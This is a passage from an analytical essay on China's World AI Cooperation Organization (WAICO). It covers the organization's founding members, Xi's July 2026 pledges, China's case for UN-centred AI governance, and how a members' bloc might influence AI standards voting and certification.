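| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
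| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |

That makes 37. By early November Chinese officials were counting 38 founding members.

The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* points out that no G7 country or European Union member was among the original 29. India, South Korea, Singapore and Israel did not sign in July either. China almost certainly has a larger AI industry than all the other members combined, so they have much more to gain from Chinese technology than China has from theirs.

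WAICO has been more successful in Southeast Asia, where seven of ASEAN's eleven members had signed by the end of July. Its membership still fell well short of China's diplomatic reach. Officials from 102 countries and international organisations attended that month's Shanghai conference, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Thailand's prime minister spoke at the opening, and state media reported that he and the other leaders expected WAICO to play an important role, but Thailand was not among the 29 signatories.

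### Pledges and activity since the signing

Xi gave the developing countries something more concrete the next day. *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026), a Xinhua report, lists his promises:

- 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars for developing countries over five years
- centres for applying AI, to be set up with ASEAN, the Arab League, the African Union, the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO) and BRICS
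- access for 30 countries to MAZU, a Chinese system that uses AI to warn of dangerous weather

If China gave every training place to the 37 other members of WAICO, each would get about

$$\frac{5{,}000}{5 \times 37} \approx 27$$

places a year. The offer covers developing countries in general, so the real number per country will be lower, and some of the places will be at seminars. That won't create an AI industry anywhere. It could still make a difference to standards, because a small country may have only two or three officials who deal with them. If those officials learn how to test an AI system from Chinese instructors using Chinese documents, they will probably reach for the same documents when they write a tender.

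*世界人工智能合作组织（WAICO）推进会成功召开* (Zhang, 2026) reports that China held a meeting with the signatories on 17 July, where they discussed global governance and industrial cooperation. Tehran Times later reported on what it called WAICO's first summit, in Beijing; signatories can meet before a treaty takes effect. Iranian officials proposed a department for AI ethics, and one said some members had welcomed the idea. Another official condemned American and Israeli military use of AI and asked for fair and affordable access to models and computing power for all countries.

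China will find the request for computing power harder to meet. It can offer open-weight models at little cost, but American export controls have left it short of advanced chips for its own companies. Xi did not mention computing power in any of his July promises.

In November China was still working to get the organisation running. At a press conference on the 3rd, reported by Yicai, Wang Ruomeng of the state planning agency said China would work with other countries to align AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards. Wang also encouraged every country to build AI systems suited to its own culture. These aims are compatible if members share formats and test methods but keep their own rules about content, and would conflict if China also asked members to adopt its content rules.

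China has also invited its rivals to join WAICO. In an article published before the November summit in Shenzhen, its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, called on the United States to join, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. The Azerbaijani newspaper Zerkalo, in *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*, cites a Brussels newsletter's report, based on unnamed sources, that China had also invited the European Commission.

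### China's case for universal bodies

At the Shanghai conference, UN secretary-general António Guterres said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" and that every nation needs a seat at the table. China's diplomats usually make the same argument. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) also quotes him calling WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative.

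Lesotho, for example, has no large AI company to send engineers to SC 42 and no safety institute to join the network. But its employers may use foreign software to sort job applications, and its government may buy a foreign chatbot. Lesotho does have a vote in the General Assembly, equal to that of the United States.

China has its own reasons to prefer the UN. Other members can't exclude it the way Western governments excluded it from the network of safety institutes, and many developing countries already cooperate with China. Its commitment to the UN is conditional, though. In the official English report of his speech, Xi asks for recognition of the UN's "important role" in AI governance, while the China Today article uses the stronger phrase "central role".

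A vote also doesn't give Lesotho anyone to read a technical draft. The UN has tried to address part of this problem through General Assembly resolution 79/325, of August 2025, which created an independent scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence on AI. In the Dialogue, governments and others discuss how to respond. The Assembly, including China, adopted the resolution by consensus. The first Dialogue was due in Geneva in July 2026, the month China launched WAICO.

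Neither body writes technical standards. If the UN had the main role in AI governance, as Chinese officials say it should, the ITU would probably do more of the standards work, and China is stronger there than in ISO or the IEC. Some developing countries would welcome that because their communications ministries already attend ITU meetings, but critics of the ITU's work on facial recognition would be less pleased.

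### Whether WAICO is a rival order

The Decoder's *China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization is President Xi's clearest play* describes WAICO's founding as a bid to build a parallel system of AI governance outside Western influence. Financial Express treats WAICO as a counterweight to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for minerals, chips and AI infrastructure. India and the EU have joined Pax Silica.

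The membership lists and Xi's remarks support this view. Xi objected to countries "overstretching" national security in AI, which The Decoder reads as a criticism of American export controls. The Shanghai conference's statement also supported new international trade rules for AI supply chains, according to Financial Express. If WAICO's members agreed on such rules, they would be challenging Washington on the subject that Pax Silica covers.

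But a separate order needs rules that conflict with the existing ones, and members that follow the new rules instead. Serbia would find that difficult because its standards body belongs to CEN and CENELEC, so it has to adopt European AI standards such as EN 18286 and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with them. Kenya is a founding member of both WAICO and the network of safety institutes, and evidently saw no need to choose between them. China itself continues to work in SC 42, where it needs other members' votes to pass the standards it has proposed.

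China's invitations to the United States and the European Union are weaker evidence of openness. China gives up nothing by making them, and if they are refused, it can say that the West prefers its own groups.

The Business Times argues that WAICO doesn't need formal authority to influence how countries use AI. That seems right, because an organisation with no power to make rules could still change which systems its members buy, which standards they know about and how they vote in other organisations. The term "rival order" therefore seems a poor guide to what to watch.

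### What a bloc could do to standards

WAICO's members could vote together in ISO and the IEC. Suppose that 15 of them are among SC 42's 49 P-members, and that 10 others vote on a draft from outside the committee. If all 49 P-members vote too and nobody abstains, there are 59 votes. Fifteen negative votes are enough to stop the draft, since

$$\frac{15}{59} \approx 25.4\%$$

is just over the permitted quarter. The 25 members of the bloc could do this with ten votes to spare.

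The ten outside votes would do little to help the bloc pass a contested draft. They would lower the number of P-members it needs in favour from 37 to 35, so it would still have to win over 20 of the 34 that don't belong to it. These membership figures are invented, and some WAICO members may not have a vote in ISO, but a more generous guess would not change the bloc's position much.

Coordination is easier in the ITU, where a ministry that works with China in WAICO can instruct its own delegation. The 38 countries make up about a fifth of the ITU's members, but few technical texts there go to a vote, so the bloc would contribute mainly by submitting texts, supporting them in the study groups and discouraging objections.

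Shared certification could have a larger commercial effect than either. Suppose Indonesia and Kazakhstan agreed to accept a Chinese laboratory's test of an AI system for hospitals. A Chinese supplier would need only that one test, while an American competitor would have to pay for another or use the same laboratory. The governments would have to agree on a test method, approve each other's laboratories, and decide who is responsible if a certified system harms a patient. China and Russia have a working group on shared certification, but it is still at the research stage.

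Members could also adopt Chinese specifications by buying or accepting Chinese systems. An African city that takes traffic software from one of the new cooperation centres may have to choose cameras that can exchange data with it, and the next supplier's products would then have to be compatible with both. MAZU would make its users less dependent on Chinese specifications if it follows the international data formats that weather services already share.

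The evidence for this mostly concerns intentions. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* reproduces a text in which the SCO's members promise to strengthen coordination of "development strategies, governance rules, and technical standards". Xi asked for coordination on the same three subjects in July, and Wang repeated them in November. All ten SCO members except India have also signed the WAICO agreement, so the two groups could easily share this work. The promise does not show that the members have voted together on a standard, accepted each other's certificates or written a common specification into a contract. Coordinated voting would also be hard to recognise, since countries may vote the same way simply because they agree with the text.

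### The gap that others left

Supporters of WAICO reply that its Western critics haven't offered most countries anything similar. The China Today article calls existing AI governance fragmented, centred on developed countries and too concerned with security. The article reads like propaganda, but its complaint has some basis. Kenya was the only African founding member of the network of safety institutes. Pax Silica is most useful to countries that can contribute minerals, factories or money. The United States has been leaving international organisations and dismantling its aid agency while China offers training.

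The gap is smaller than the article suggests. Every government can take part in the UN Dialogue, and many developing countries already belong to SC 42. About 155 of the UN's 193 members are not in WAICO, so it has no better claim to represent the world than a group of Western countries does.

The supporters are most convincing on practical help. The UN panel's report won't cover how Lesotho's health ministry can check a supplier's claims about its diagnostic software, but a two-week course might, even if the instructor works mainly from Chinese standards. Western governments that worry about this influence could offer their own course.
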